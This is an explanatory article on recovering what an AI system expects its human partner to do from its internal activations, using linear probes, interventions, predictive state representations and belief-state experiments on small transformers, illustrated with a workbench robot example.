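# Reading what an AI expects its human partner to do from its internal representations

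## What it means to read an AI's expectations about a person

An AI system that works with people has to account in some way for what those people will do. Some systems compute an explicit prediction and store it where an engineer can look it up. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, usually have no such place. If a network predicts what a person will do, the prediction is somewhere among thousands of unlabelled internal numbers. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute internally, has methods for finding such information. Researchers have so far only partly answered whether those methods can recover what an AI expects its human partner to do, and whether people can then check and correct that expectation.

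Suppose an assistant robot is fetching parts for a person who is putting together a small cabinet at a workbench. The robot has just picked up a hinge and can hold it out, wait, or put it down within reach. The best choice depends on whether the person will take it. Holding the hinge out saves time if the person is about to look for one, but the robot's arm will be in the way if they have both hands on a glued joint.

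*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carried wooden pieces, brushes and paint to 20 people, one at a time, as they sat at a desk making a birdhouse. A network used the positions of 25 points on the person's face and upper body to determine when the robot should approach, stretch out its arm and withdraw it. On recordings of earlier sessions, the network's timing matched a human operator's about 98% of the time. With live participants, an observer rated about 37% of the handovers as bad. In the painting stage, 15 of the 20 people experienced at least one timing error, mostly because the network misclassified painting gestures as a sign that the person was ready.

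That network learned to copy the operator and was not trained to predict the person. It may represent something like "this person is about to take the part", or it may only link certain arm positions to robot movement. The robot's behavior would look much the same in either case.

### Why look inside

Wrong expectations do the most damage, and the person learns of them only from the consequences of the robot's actions. A robot that wrongly expects agreement holds out the hinge to someone who has decided not to use it. One that wrongly expects inattention goes ahead without waiting for a nod the person was about to give. One that wrongly expects competence hands over a part without explaining how to fit it.

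On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was edging around sandbags in Mountain View, California, at about 2 miles per hour when it struck the side of a passing bus. The car had detected the bus but, according to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), had predicted that it would yield. The test driver had assumed the same. The engineers replayed the incident in a simulator, along with thousands of variations. Because they knew which prediction had failed, they could change the software to treat large vehicles as less likely to give way. Finding the failed prediction is itself a research problem in a network that goes straight from camera images to movements.

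Expecting too much competence from a person may be the most common of these errors, since an AI that has practised only with copies of itself has had only one kind of partner. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, warned that agents that assume their partner is optimal, or like themselves, can learn routines that don't fit how people play. Language models seem to have a related bias. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models assumed people were highly rational decision-makers.

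Asking the AI what it expects helps, but its answer is weak evidence. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reasoning a language model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes probes that detect a model's decision to act before the decision appears in its text.

Watching the robot doesn't show how likely it thinks a person is to accept its help. Say that offering a hinge at the right moment earns 1 point and interrupting the person loses 3. If *p* is the probability that the person takes the hinge, offering it is worthwhile when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 3, which means when *p* is above 0.75. A robot that offers the hinge may therefore put the probability at 0.8 or 0.99. It may also put it at 0.3, if its training had no penalty for interruptions.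 If it interrupts too often, the repair depends on the cause, since a robot that overestimates *p* needs a better forecast, while one trained without the penalty needs to give interruptions more weight.

### What an AI might represent about a person

A representation, in the broad sense used here, is a pattern of activity inside a network that carries information about something. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that predicts some property of that agent from part of the interaction history. The property can be of several kinds, and it helps to distinguish them.

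| Kind of content | Example at the workbench |
|---|---|
| Traits | The person is a left-handed beginner of about sixty |
| Mental states | The person wants to hang the door next and believes the hinges are still on the shelf |
| Next action | The person will take the hinge within five seconds |
| Course of behaviour | The person will accept parts during assembly and ignore the robot once the gluing starts |

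Most experiments read traits or mental states, probably because these are easier to label than behaviour. An experimenter who invents a user already knows the user's age, and one who writes a story knows what each character saw, but labelling behaviour requires somebody to act.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and goals, to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Prediction also requires an assumption about how people act on their beliefs and goals, and that assumption can be wrong even when the attributed beliefs and goals are right. For example, a robot may correctly represent that a person wants a hinge and has seen the robot holding one, but still be wrong about what the person will do in the next five seconds, because the person prefers to finish tightening a screw first.

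The expectations here are the other two kinds, what the person will do next and how their behaviour will continue after that. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) defines the task of predicting a particular computer user's next action from a record of screenshots, keystrokes and clicks. Longer-run behaviour can be described with a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The rule may involve chance. Albrecht and Stone write it as P(*a* | *H*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* after a history *H* of observations.

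The probability of a person's next action does not determine the probability of a longer sequence of actions. Suppose two people each have a 0.8 chance of taking the next part a robot offers. The first decides afresh every time, so the chance of taking five parts in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The second takes every part on four days out of five and none on the other day, so the chance of taking five in a row is 0.8. After a single refusal, the robot should keep offering parts to the first person but wait until the next day to offer the second person another. A robot that has only the 0.8 forecast cannot tell the two people apart. Predictive state representations, a theory motivated by this limitation, describe a situation by the probabilities of whole sequences of this kind.

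### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. For the robot, the input is a camera image, the positions of its joints and perhaps an instruction, and the output is a movement. Anything the network computes about the person between input and output must be in the activations.

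A probe is a small separate model that predicts a chosen property from those numbers. In the linear case, the usual one, it computes

*p̂* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each of them a weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To build one for the workbench, a researcher might record 1,000 occasions on which the robot offered a part, save the activations of one layer from just before the arm moved, and label each occasion 1 if the person took the part and 0 if not. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions come close to the labels on 800 of the occasions. The score that counts comes from the other 200, the held-out data. With several thousand activations and only 800 examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so its score on the training data means little. Bhardwaj, Duan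 and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, followed the same recipe with a working robot network. They ran 300 recordings of successful tasks through it, held back a fifth, and trained a linear probe to read off how much of the task remained.

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how the data are divided. If the same people appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score higher by picking up their individual habits. Tian and colleagues' classifier for where to hand over an object was right 78.6% of the time on new episodes from people in its training data and 74.1% of the time on new people. The score also needs a baseline. If people take 70% of the parts, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 70% of the time. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a further check: training the same probe on random labels and subtracting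 that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

The robot's camera records the person's hand, so the activations almost certainly contain its position, and a hand moving towards the hinge is a good sign that the person will take it. A probe for the person's actions can combine these facts into a forecast that the network never made. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what one can compute from a representation and what the representation encodes. They recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with those from random representations. For the robot, a comparison with a probe given only the hand position would be equally informative.

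Researchers can also mistake the robot's own plan for an expectation about the person. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) shows that linear probes can predict a model's likely future behavior from its activations. When a robot holds out a hinge, the person often takes it, so a probe for "the person will take it" may actually detect "the arm is about to move". Telling the two apart requires many cases where the robot offered and the person declined.

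Even a flawless probe leaves open whether the network does anything with the information. For that, researchers intervene: they change the activations on purpose and watch whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One way is removal, which deletes the part of *h* that lies along the probe's direction *w*. Another is patching, which copies activations from one situation into another. Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the smallest steering change that moves a linear reading *w* · *h* + *b* from its present value *r* to a target *c*. It is

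*u* = (*c* − *r*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²,

and adding *u* to *h* makes the reading exactly *c*.

A probe's accuracy at a layer may not show whether the network uses the information there. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts the shapes in an image, from one to ten. In its last layers, probes on the patches containing shapes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping in patches from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but the same swap did change the answer.

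### Four steps

These methods suggest four things to establish about any supposed expectation: that the information is present, that the AI uses it, that it matches what the person does, and that correcting it has the intended effect.

Probes, used with the precautions above, can test whether a network's internal state carries a piece of information. On the loosest view, carrying the information is enough to make that state a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, classify how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and find that some require only that a state carry information while others require that the system also use it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a strict definition that requires information, use and the possibility of being wrong. Some criteria for saying that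 a network holds a belief are stricter still. Using the loose sense of the word and testing for the other properties separately at least makes clear which of them a given experiment has shown.

Testing whether an AI uses an expectation requires changing that expectation and observing what the AI does. Under the earlier assumptions, the robot at the workbench should extend its arm only when its expectation is above 0.75. Lowering the expectation from 0.95 to 0.85 should therefore change nothing, while lowering it to 0.5 should keep the arm back, even though the camera image is the same. A null result is harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold the same information in several places, so if its behaviour stays the same after the information is removed from one of them, that does not prove the removed information was unused.

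Matching the person, which seems the simplest of the four, is hard to check with the probe described above because that probe was trained on what people did. Training fits it to whatever in the activations best predicts the person's action, so where the robot's own expectation is false, training pulls the probe away from that expectation. Such a probe can be accurate while the robot is badly mistaken. To detect the mistake, a researcher needs a readout of what the robot expects, perhaps one fitted on clear-cut occasions when expectation and outcome agree, and then has to apply it where the two might differ. If the robot's expectations match the person, then over a hundred occasions when the readout gives 0.8, the person should take the part on about eighty.

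What counts as an error depends on the system's task. Imagine a pattern of activity that appears both when a person reaches for the hinge and when they reach for the glue. If representing is only carrying information, the pattern represents "hinge or glue" and is never wrong. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that brain activity that responds to both faces and face-like electrical outlets becomes a misrepresentation only once we specify the system's task. For a robot whose job is to hand over parts, treating a reach for the glue as a reach for the hinge is a mistake.

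Changing an expectation in any direction can show that the robot uses it, but correcting it means replacing a wrong expectation with a better one and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, the robot should stop offering hinges to someone who is gluing but still bring one when asked. Buurmeijer and colleagues achieved this sort of precision with features of a robot's own movement, keeping them closer to set limits while the robot continued its tasks. Expectations about a person are likely to be harder to correct. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction found in one setting may fail in another, and that it may shift several features at once. The person also reacts to the robot's new behavior. Once the robot stops interrupting, they may begin to accept parts again, and the corrected expectation will then be out of date and need rechecking.

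## Predictive state representations: describing a partner by testable predictions

A probe for "the person will take the next part" recovers a single prediction. That can be too little, as the two people who each take 80% of the parts show. A researcher could keep adding predictions about longer sequences without knowing when to stop. Predictive state representations (PSRs) come with a definition of when a set of predictions is complete. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed them as an alternative to models built on unobservable states.

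The standard model of that older kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To use one for the workbench, an engineer would list the conditions the person might be in, such as "in need of a part" and "busy", then specify how one condition leads to another and how likely the person is to take a part in each condition. The robot cannot see the condition, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each one. A PSR's state consists of the probabilities that the robot would observe particular results if it took particular actions, so it needs no list of conditions.

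### Histories and tests

Time in a PSR runs in steps. At each step the robot takes an action *a* and then makes an observation *o*. A history *h* is the sequence of actions and observations so far (the letter stood for activations earlier). A test *t* is a sequence of the same form that might come next, for instance "offer a part, the person takes it; offer another, the person refuses". The test succeeds if the robot carries out the actions and gets those observations in that order. The prediction for a test of *m* steps is the probability of success after the history *h*:

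P(*t* | *h*) = P(*o*₁, …, *o*ₘ | *h*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ).

A PSR gives separate predictions for different actions the robot might take, whereas a successor representation sums up how often each state is expected to follow under one policy. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) treats the actions in a test as interventions, which matters when someone other than the robot chose the actions in the data. In the birdhouse experiment, a human operator timed the handovers. An operator offers a part when the person looks ready, so the share of parts taken in such recordings probably overstates the share people would take if the robot chose when to offer them.

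A set of tests is a PSR if its probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test, after any history.

### A person who is sometimes busy

Suppose that the person at the workbench is always in one of two conditions. In need of a part, they take an offered one with probability 0.9. When busy, they take it with probability 0.2. From one offer to the next, need persists with probability 0.7 and busyness with probability 0.8. Let *n* be the probability that the person is in need now, and *p* the probability that they take the next part. Then

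*p* = 0.9*n* + 0.2(1 − *n*) = 0.2 + 0.7*n*.

Now consider two takes in a row. A person who starts in need takes the first part with probability 0.9. By the second offer they are still in need with probability 0.7 and busy with probability 0.3, so they take the second part with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Both together have probability 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.621. For a person who starts out busy, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.068. Weighting the two cases by *n* and 1 − *n*, and then replacing *n* with (*p* − 0.2)/0.7, gives

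P(take, take) = 0.79*p* − 0.09.

Need and busyness have dropped out of the formula. The same steps give P(refuse, take) = 0.33 − 0.29*p*.

The robot can revise its prediction with these two formulas alone. After a take, the new *p* is the probability of two takes divided by the probability of the first, or (0.79*p* − 0.09)/*p*. After a refusal, it is (0.33 − 0.29*p*)/(1 − *p*). Starting from *p* = 0.55, a take raises the prediction to 0.3445/0.55, about 0.626, and a refusal lowers it to 0.1705/0.45, about 0.379.

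A robot with the hidden-state model, where *p* = 0.55 corresponds to *n* = 0.5, gets the same numbers in more steps. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the person was to be in need, given the response, then allows for a possible change of condition before the next offer, and finally turns the result into a prediction.

| Response | Probability the person was in need | Probability of need at the next offer | Prediction for the next offer |
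|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the part | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.818 | 0.7 × 0.818 + 0.2 × 0.182 = 0.609 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.609 = 0.626 |
| Refuses it | 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.111 | 0.7 × 0.111 + 0.2 × 0.889 = 0.256 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.256 = 0.379 |

The two robots will always agree, because *p* and *n* lie on a straight line and each determines the other.

The robot can also let a turn pass. If waiting has no effect on the person, the probability of a take at the following turn is 0.24 + 0.5*p*. Waiting one turn after the refusal brings the prediction from 0.379 back up to about 0.429, and a long wait brings it close to 0.48, its value when the robot has no recent evidence.

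### The system-dynamics matrix

Littman and colleagues derived PSRs from POMDPs. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, found a way to do without the POMDP. They imagined a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, where each cell contains the probability of that test after that history. They called it the system-dynamics matrix. It is infinite in both directions, but a corner of it for the person at the workbench is easy to fill in:

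| History | take | refuse | take, take | refuse, take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.345 | 0.171 |
| take | 0.626 | 0.374 | 0.405 | 0.148 |
| refuse | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.209 | 0.220 |

The third column adds no information to the first two. In every row it is 0.70 times the "take" column minus 0.09 times the "refuse" column, which is the formula 0.79*p* − 0.09 rewritten using the fact that the two columns add up to 1. The fourth column is 0.04 times "take" plus 0.33 times "refuse". Every further column, however long its test, is also a weighted sum of "take" and "refuse".

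The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others in this way. Singh and colleagues call it the linear dimension of the system, and for this person it is 2. The tests that label such a set of columns are the core tests, and their probabilities are the state. The probabilities of "take" and "refuse" must add up to 1, so the single number *p* was enough to track both.

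In general, let *Q* be a set of core tests and *p*(*Q* | *h*) the list of their probabilities after the history *h*. Every test *t* has a fixed list of weights *m*ₜ, the same after every history, such that

P(*t* | *h*) = *p*(*Q* | *h*) · *m*ₜ.

When the robot takes action *a* and observes *o*, it updates each core test *q* by the rule

P(*q* | *h a o*) = P(*a o q* | *h*) / P(*a o* | *h*).

The numerator is the probability of observing *o* and then passing the test *q*, and the denominator is the probability of observing *o*. Each is the probability of passing a test, so the robot can compute both from its present state with fixed weights. The update from 0.55 to 0.626 used this rule.

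A system-dynamics matrix can also describe a person who changes, such as someone who gets used to the robot over an afternoon. The matrix may then have a higher rank, because the robot has to keep track of how accustomed the person has become.

### Comparison with other models

The main theorem of Littman and colleagues is that any environment a finite POMDP can represent also has a linear PSR with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. A description based on predictions is therefore never larger than one based on hidden states, at least by this count.

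The proof gives each test an outcome vector, which lists the test's probability from each hidden state. At the workbench, "take" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), "refuse" has (0.1, 0.8) and "take, take" has (0.621, 0.068). With *k* hidden states, each vector has *k* entries, so at most *k* vectors can be linearly independent, and any other vector is a weighted sum of those. The robot predicts a test's probability by averaging the entries of its vector, weighted by the belief state, so each of the other tests' predictions is the same weighted sum of the independent tests' predictions. Littman and colleagues also gave a procedure for finding the core tests when the POMDP is known. It starts with the empty test, adds one action and observation at the front, and keeps the longer test only if its vector is linearly independent of those already kept. No test it finds is longer than *k* steps.

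The theorem does not hold in reverse. Singh and colleagues cite a counterexample from Jaeger, who developed a closely related theory. His system has linear dimension 3, but no finite hidden-state model can reproduce it. PSR weights can be negative, like the −0.09 above, whereas the probabilities that make up a hidden-state model cannot. Nothing suggests that people at workbenches behave like Jaeger's system, but the result means that a search for a short list of mental states can fail even where a short list of predictions exists.

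The robot could also remember the last few events instead of keeping either kind of state. Littman and colleagues showed the weakness of this with a system of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end, and produces a 1 if it was already there and a 0 if not. The probability of a 1 on a reset is 1 straight after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down towards 0.2. A memory of fixed length can't hold every possible run of floats, so it can never predict this system exactly. A linear PSR can do so with five tests, and two tests are enough if the calculations may be nonlinear.

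### Why predictions are easier to check than mental states

A researcher who reads "*p* = 0.63" from a robot can check the prediction against the person's responses to the robot's offers. To check a reading of "busy, 0.4", the researcher first has to define "busy". They could then ask the person, which interrupts them, or hire annotators to watch the video, who may disagree much more about whether someone is busy than about whether a hand closed on the hinge.

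The prediction can then be scored mostly by counting. Suppose the robot makes 200 offers, each time predicting a 0.63 probability that the person takes the part. If the prediction is right, the person should take 126 parts, give or take about 14. A count of 90 would show that the robot expects too much cooperation, even without a theory of why.

Longer tests catch errors that tests of a single offer miss. A robot that treats every offer as independent could correctly predict a 0.55 chance that its partner takes the next offer, but still put the chance of two takes in a row at 0.55², or about 0.303, when the true figure is 0.345. Distinguishing 0.303 from 0.345 with reasonable confidence requires around 500 pairs of offers, all starting from the same predicted state.

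Jaeger's models come in two versions, one whose state is a list of predictions and one whose state has no interpretation. Singh and colleagues considered the second version unverifiable and hard to learn because nothing in the system's data corresponds directly to the numbers in its state.

The argument has a gap, though, because a prediction of the form "if offered a part, the person will take it" can be scored only when the robot makes the offer. A robot that stops offering whenever *p* is low collects no evidence about its low predictions, which may be the wrong ones. To check them, it would have to bother the person with some offers it expects them to refuse.

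There is also a case for keeping the labels, because mental states are useful to people largely for predicting behavior in situations nobody listed beforehand. An engineer who knows that someone is gluing can guess that the person will ignore a ringing phone, even though the robot has never seen a phone. A PSR covers every test that one can build from the robot's actions and observations, including many that nobody has tried, but it doesn't guarantee predictions about anything outside them.

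### Different states with the same predictions

Suppose a second engineer models the same person with the same numbers, but calls the two conditions "trusts the robot" and "distrusts the robot". Both models give every test the same probability, so they have the same PSR, and no record of offers and responses can be evidence for one over the other. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) defines state in the same way, so that two histories lead to the same state when every future test has the same probability after both.

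The robot doesn't need the missing label to decide when to offer a part. The label matters to someone who wants to improve the collaboration, because a busy person needs time while a distrustful one may need an explanation. The robot had no action for explaining. If it were given one, a distrustful person might accept more parts after an explanation while a busy one might not, so tests that include the explanation would have different probabilities for the two. How finely a PSR distinguishes a person's states therefore depends on what the robot can do and see.

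Two partners can have the same predictive state even though the robot should treat them differently. For example, two busy people might refuse parts equally often and become free equally quickly, but an unwanted offer does almost no harm to one person's work and spoils a glued joint in the other's. Suppose a successful offer earns 1 point and the probability of success, *p*, is 0.4. If an interruption loses 0.1 points, an offer is worth 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34 points on average. If an interruption loses 3 points, an offer is worth 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points.

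Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, proved that a PSR can fail to reproduce a POMDP's rewards and worked out when this happens. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent's task, and in a POMDP it can depend on the hidden state. A linear PSR can reproduce the rewards exactly only if the list of rewards by hidden state is a weighted sum of the core tests' outcome vectors. In their main example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other, but never observes whether it is carrying anything. The POMDP has ten states, two for each cell (with and without a load), but the PSR needs only five tests because the load doesn't affect anything the agent observes.

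The reward depends on the load, but the closest a linear PSR can get is to give half a point for being at either end, loaded or not. The best plan under that approximation is to go to one end and stay there. Under the true rewards, that plan earned 0.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for moving at random and 4.5 for shuttling back and forth. Baisero and Amato found this problem in 8 of the 63 test environments they examined, most of them standard ones. The problem is therefore fairly uncommon, but its consequences were severe in most of the cases they could solve.

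Their solution is to store expected rewards along with the probabilities of tests. Plans based on these extended states did as well as plans based on the POMDP in all six environments where they could compare the two. With a human partner, though, someone has to rate how bad each interruption was, which brings back some of the labelling that predictions were supposed to avoid.

### What to look for in a trained network

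PSR theory specifies which distinctions a state must preserve, but not how a trained network encodes them. A network could encode the robot's prediction as *p*, as the probability of need *n*, or as 3*p* − 2, which is −0.35 when *p* is 0.55. All three contain the same information. There is also no single correct set of core tests. "Take" and "take, take" would work as well as "take" and "refuse", and Baisero and Amato note that a system has infinitely many core sets, all of the same size. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) points out that even for a given PSR, the matrices that update the state may not be unique. A researcher who finds no unit in the network that stands for "take" has therefore learned very little.

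A linear probe fits the theory better. In a linear PSR, the probability of every test is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, and this remains true under any invertible linear change of coordinates. If a network stores a linear PSR in any such form, linear probes should recover the probability of any test, including tests the network was not trained on. Experiments on small transformers have used linear probes to look for predictive states. Finding such a state would not prove that the network uses it, which would require an intervention to test.

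Whether to expect the full state in a network depends on how it was trained. *VJEPA* (2026) describes an architecture that learns by predicting representations of its future input, and presents it as a neural version of a PSR that compresses predictions into a list of internal numbers. Such training encourages a network to keep whatever helps it predict, more than training a robot only to act well does. If the robot holds the part back at both 0.626 and 0.379, it can drop the difference between those values unless that difference affects a later decision.

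### Learning predictive states from data

So far we have assumed that the robot starts with the right numbers. In practice, someone has to find a set of core tests (the discovery problem) and then estimate the weights (the learning problem). Littman and colleagues left open whether this could be done by simple counting, as it can for models that use only the last few events.

Boots and colleagues answered this efficiently with a spectral method, which uses the singular value decomposition to break a matrix into its strongest patterns. They choose many more tests and groups of histories than they expect to need, and count how often each test succeeds after each group. Decomposing the resulting matrix shows how many independent patterns it contains, and they keep only those. They get the update rule from a similar count, with one extra action and observation between the history and the test.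 If the sets of tests and histories are large enough, the estimates approach the true values as the data grows. The method also avoids a common problem in learning POMDPs, where the search settles on a poor model that no small change will improve. They used it to learn a model of a simulated robot that navigated by camera, and then used the model to plan successful routes.

The learned state is harder to read because each coordinate mixes many tests. Boots and colleagues warn that a coordinate can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it cannot be a probability. Individual coordinates are therefore not checkable claims about behaviour, but multiplying the state by a known matrix recovers the probabilities of the original tests, which can be checked.

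*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the system. *Optimistic MLE* (2022), however, describes a family of small systems whose observations reveal almost nothing about the hidden state. In these systems, any algorithm needs a number of samples that doubles with each step added to the task, or on the order of a million samples for a task of 20 steps. A very guarded person might pose the same difficulty, since their behaviour would give the robot little to learn from.

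PSRs can also become too large to use. Singh and colleagues give the example of a ring of *k* bits that the agent can rotate, with only one bit visible at a time. A linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests for it, or more than a million for 20 bits, although a nonlinear one needs only *k* + 1. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, concluded that exact PSRs will work only for small systems. Their factored PSRs split the observations into parts, such as the person's hands, gaze and speech, and give each part its own model. In the simplest version, each model uses only its own part of the observations, and the robot multiplies their predictions together. This keeps the models small, but the combined prediction is wrong whenever the parts are correlated, as when someone reaches for a hinge and says "thanks". Including more information from the other parts in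 each model improves accuracy but makes the models larger.

Wolfe and colleagues showed that small errors in an approximate state need not pile up. If the update rule is accurate and compressing the state adds an error of at most ε at each step, the expected error in the predictions stays below a fixed multiple of ε, however long the robot runs. (Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) For the person who is sometimes busy, their formula gives a limit of 1.4ε. The limit depends on the person changing often enough for old mistakes to stop mattering. For the person who takes every part on some days and none on others, the formula gives no limit within a day, because the person's mood doesn't change until the next morning. By this reasoning, a robot's errors about lasting traits are more likely to persist than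 its errors about passing states.

### Partners who also act

In the workbench example, the person's response was one of the robot's observations, but a person is also an agent who makes observations and chooses actions. *Tensor Decomposition for Multi-Agent Predictive State Representation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to several agents. A joint test lists what every agent does and observes at each step. The system-dynamics matrix becomes a tensor (a table with more than two dimensions), with one dimension for each agent's tests and one for the joint histories. Summing over the other agents' tests and histories can give a separate PSR for each agent.

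The number of joint tests grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has 50 tests, two agents have 2,500 joint tests and four have 6.25 million. Chen and colleagues handle this by breaking the tensor into smaller pieces, much as the spectral method does with a matrix. The resulting state is unreadable in the same way, with entries that can be negative or larger than 1.

The joint version has a drawback for reading what an AI expects of a partner, because its predictions take all the agents' actions as given. It can predict what the robot and the person will each see if the robot offers and the person reaches out, but not whether the person will reach out. A PSR can predict that only if it treats the person's actions as something the robot observes, as in the workbench example.

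### Questions in ordinary language

Tests like "take, take, refuse" are precise but narrow. In *Descriptive History Representations*, Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025) object that people have to design PSR tests by hand and that the tests are often too low-level to be useful. They replace them with questions in ordinary language, such as which of two products a user would prefer or how likely the user is to leave. A state is good if a model can use it to answer the relevant questions without seeing the history. A PSR is the special case where every question is a test and every answer is a probability.

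In their experiments, a language model read ten of a user's past interactions with films or with clothing and jewellery on Amazon, and wrote a short profile of the user. A second copy of the model was given only the profile and predicted which of two further items the user would rate higher. A prediction was correct if it matched the user's actual later ratings. Training rewarded profiles that led to correct predictions and good recommendations. For one mid-sized model, Gemma V3 12B, accuracy on films rose from 58% to 84%.

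Training also changed the copy that answered the questions, so not all of that gain can be attributed to the profiles. A comparison with human readers isolates the profiles' effect. People who had only the profile to go on predicted the users' preferences better, on the whole, with the trained version. Yet raters' scores for how well each profile summed up the user's history barely moved, from 4.58 to 4.71 out of 5. A description of a person can apparently sound accurate but leave out much of what one needs to predict them, and this became clear only when the profiles were checked against later behaviour.

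The part of the system that makes recommendations receives the user's profile but none of their history, so all its information about the user's past comes through a text that anyone can read and, in principle, edit. Most partner models lack this advantage. A network that develops a partner model during ordinary training has no such bottleneck unless its designers build one in.

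## Small transformers: predictive states found where theory says they should be

The cleanest way to test whether training gives a network a predictive state is to use artificial data, because researchers who know the process that generates the data can calculate what an ideal predictor would hold at every moment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their theory came from computational mechanics, a field that grew out of research on chaotic systems and studies what an observer must remember to predict as well as possible. Shai's research group, Simplex, has since produced much of the follow-up work.

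In these experiments, the network reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. There is no partner and there are no actions, so a test is only a sequence of symbols that might follow.

### From a hidden process to a linear fit

The main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 or each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

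An ideal predictor has these numbers but sees only the symbols, so it keeps a belief state *η*, a list of three probabilities. On seeing a symbol *x*, it changes the belief to

*η*′ = *η T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*η T*⁽ˣ⁾ 1).

Here *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the process moves from one given state to another and emits *x*. The 1 stands for a column of ones, which makes the denominator the total probability of seeing *x*. The first few updates look like this:

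| Symbols seen | Belief in states A, B and C | Probability that the next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Its shape isn't obvious from the symbols, so looking for it in a network is a demanding test.

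Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol from at most ten symbols of context. The training data contained no states or beliefs. At each position in the sequence, a transformer has a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. The researchers recorded this list, *a*, which had 64 numbers in their network, for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the weights *W* and constants *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to the ideal belief. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so they were typically about 0.02 from the ideal beliefs in a triangle with sides of 1.4.

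A regression on 64 numbers can make a network seem to represent beliefs better than it does, so Shai and colleagues checked for this. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still recovered the pattern in the other 80%. When they paired each set of activations with the belief for some other sequence, the regression placed every point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

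The Mess3 fractal alone doesn't show that a network represents anything beyond the next symbol, though. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C, so you can calculate the whole belief from the three next-symbol probabilities. A network has to work out those probabilities anyway to predict the next symbol.

### Looking past the next symbol

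A second process separates the two possibilities. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, then repeats. After the first bit of a triple, the next bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1. The two histories therefore give the same prediction for the next bit, but different predictions for the next two. After a 0, the sequence "0, 0" has probability 0.5. After a 1, it is impossible, because a second bit of 0 would make the third bit 1.

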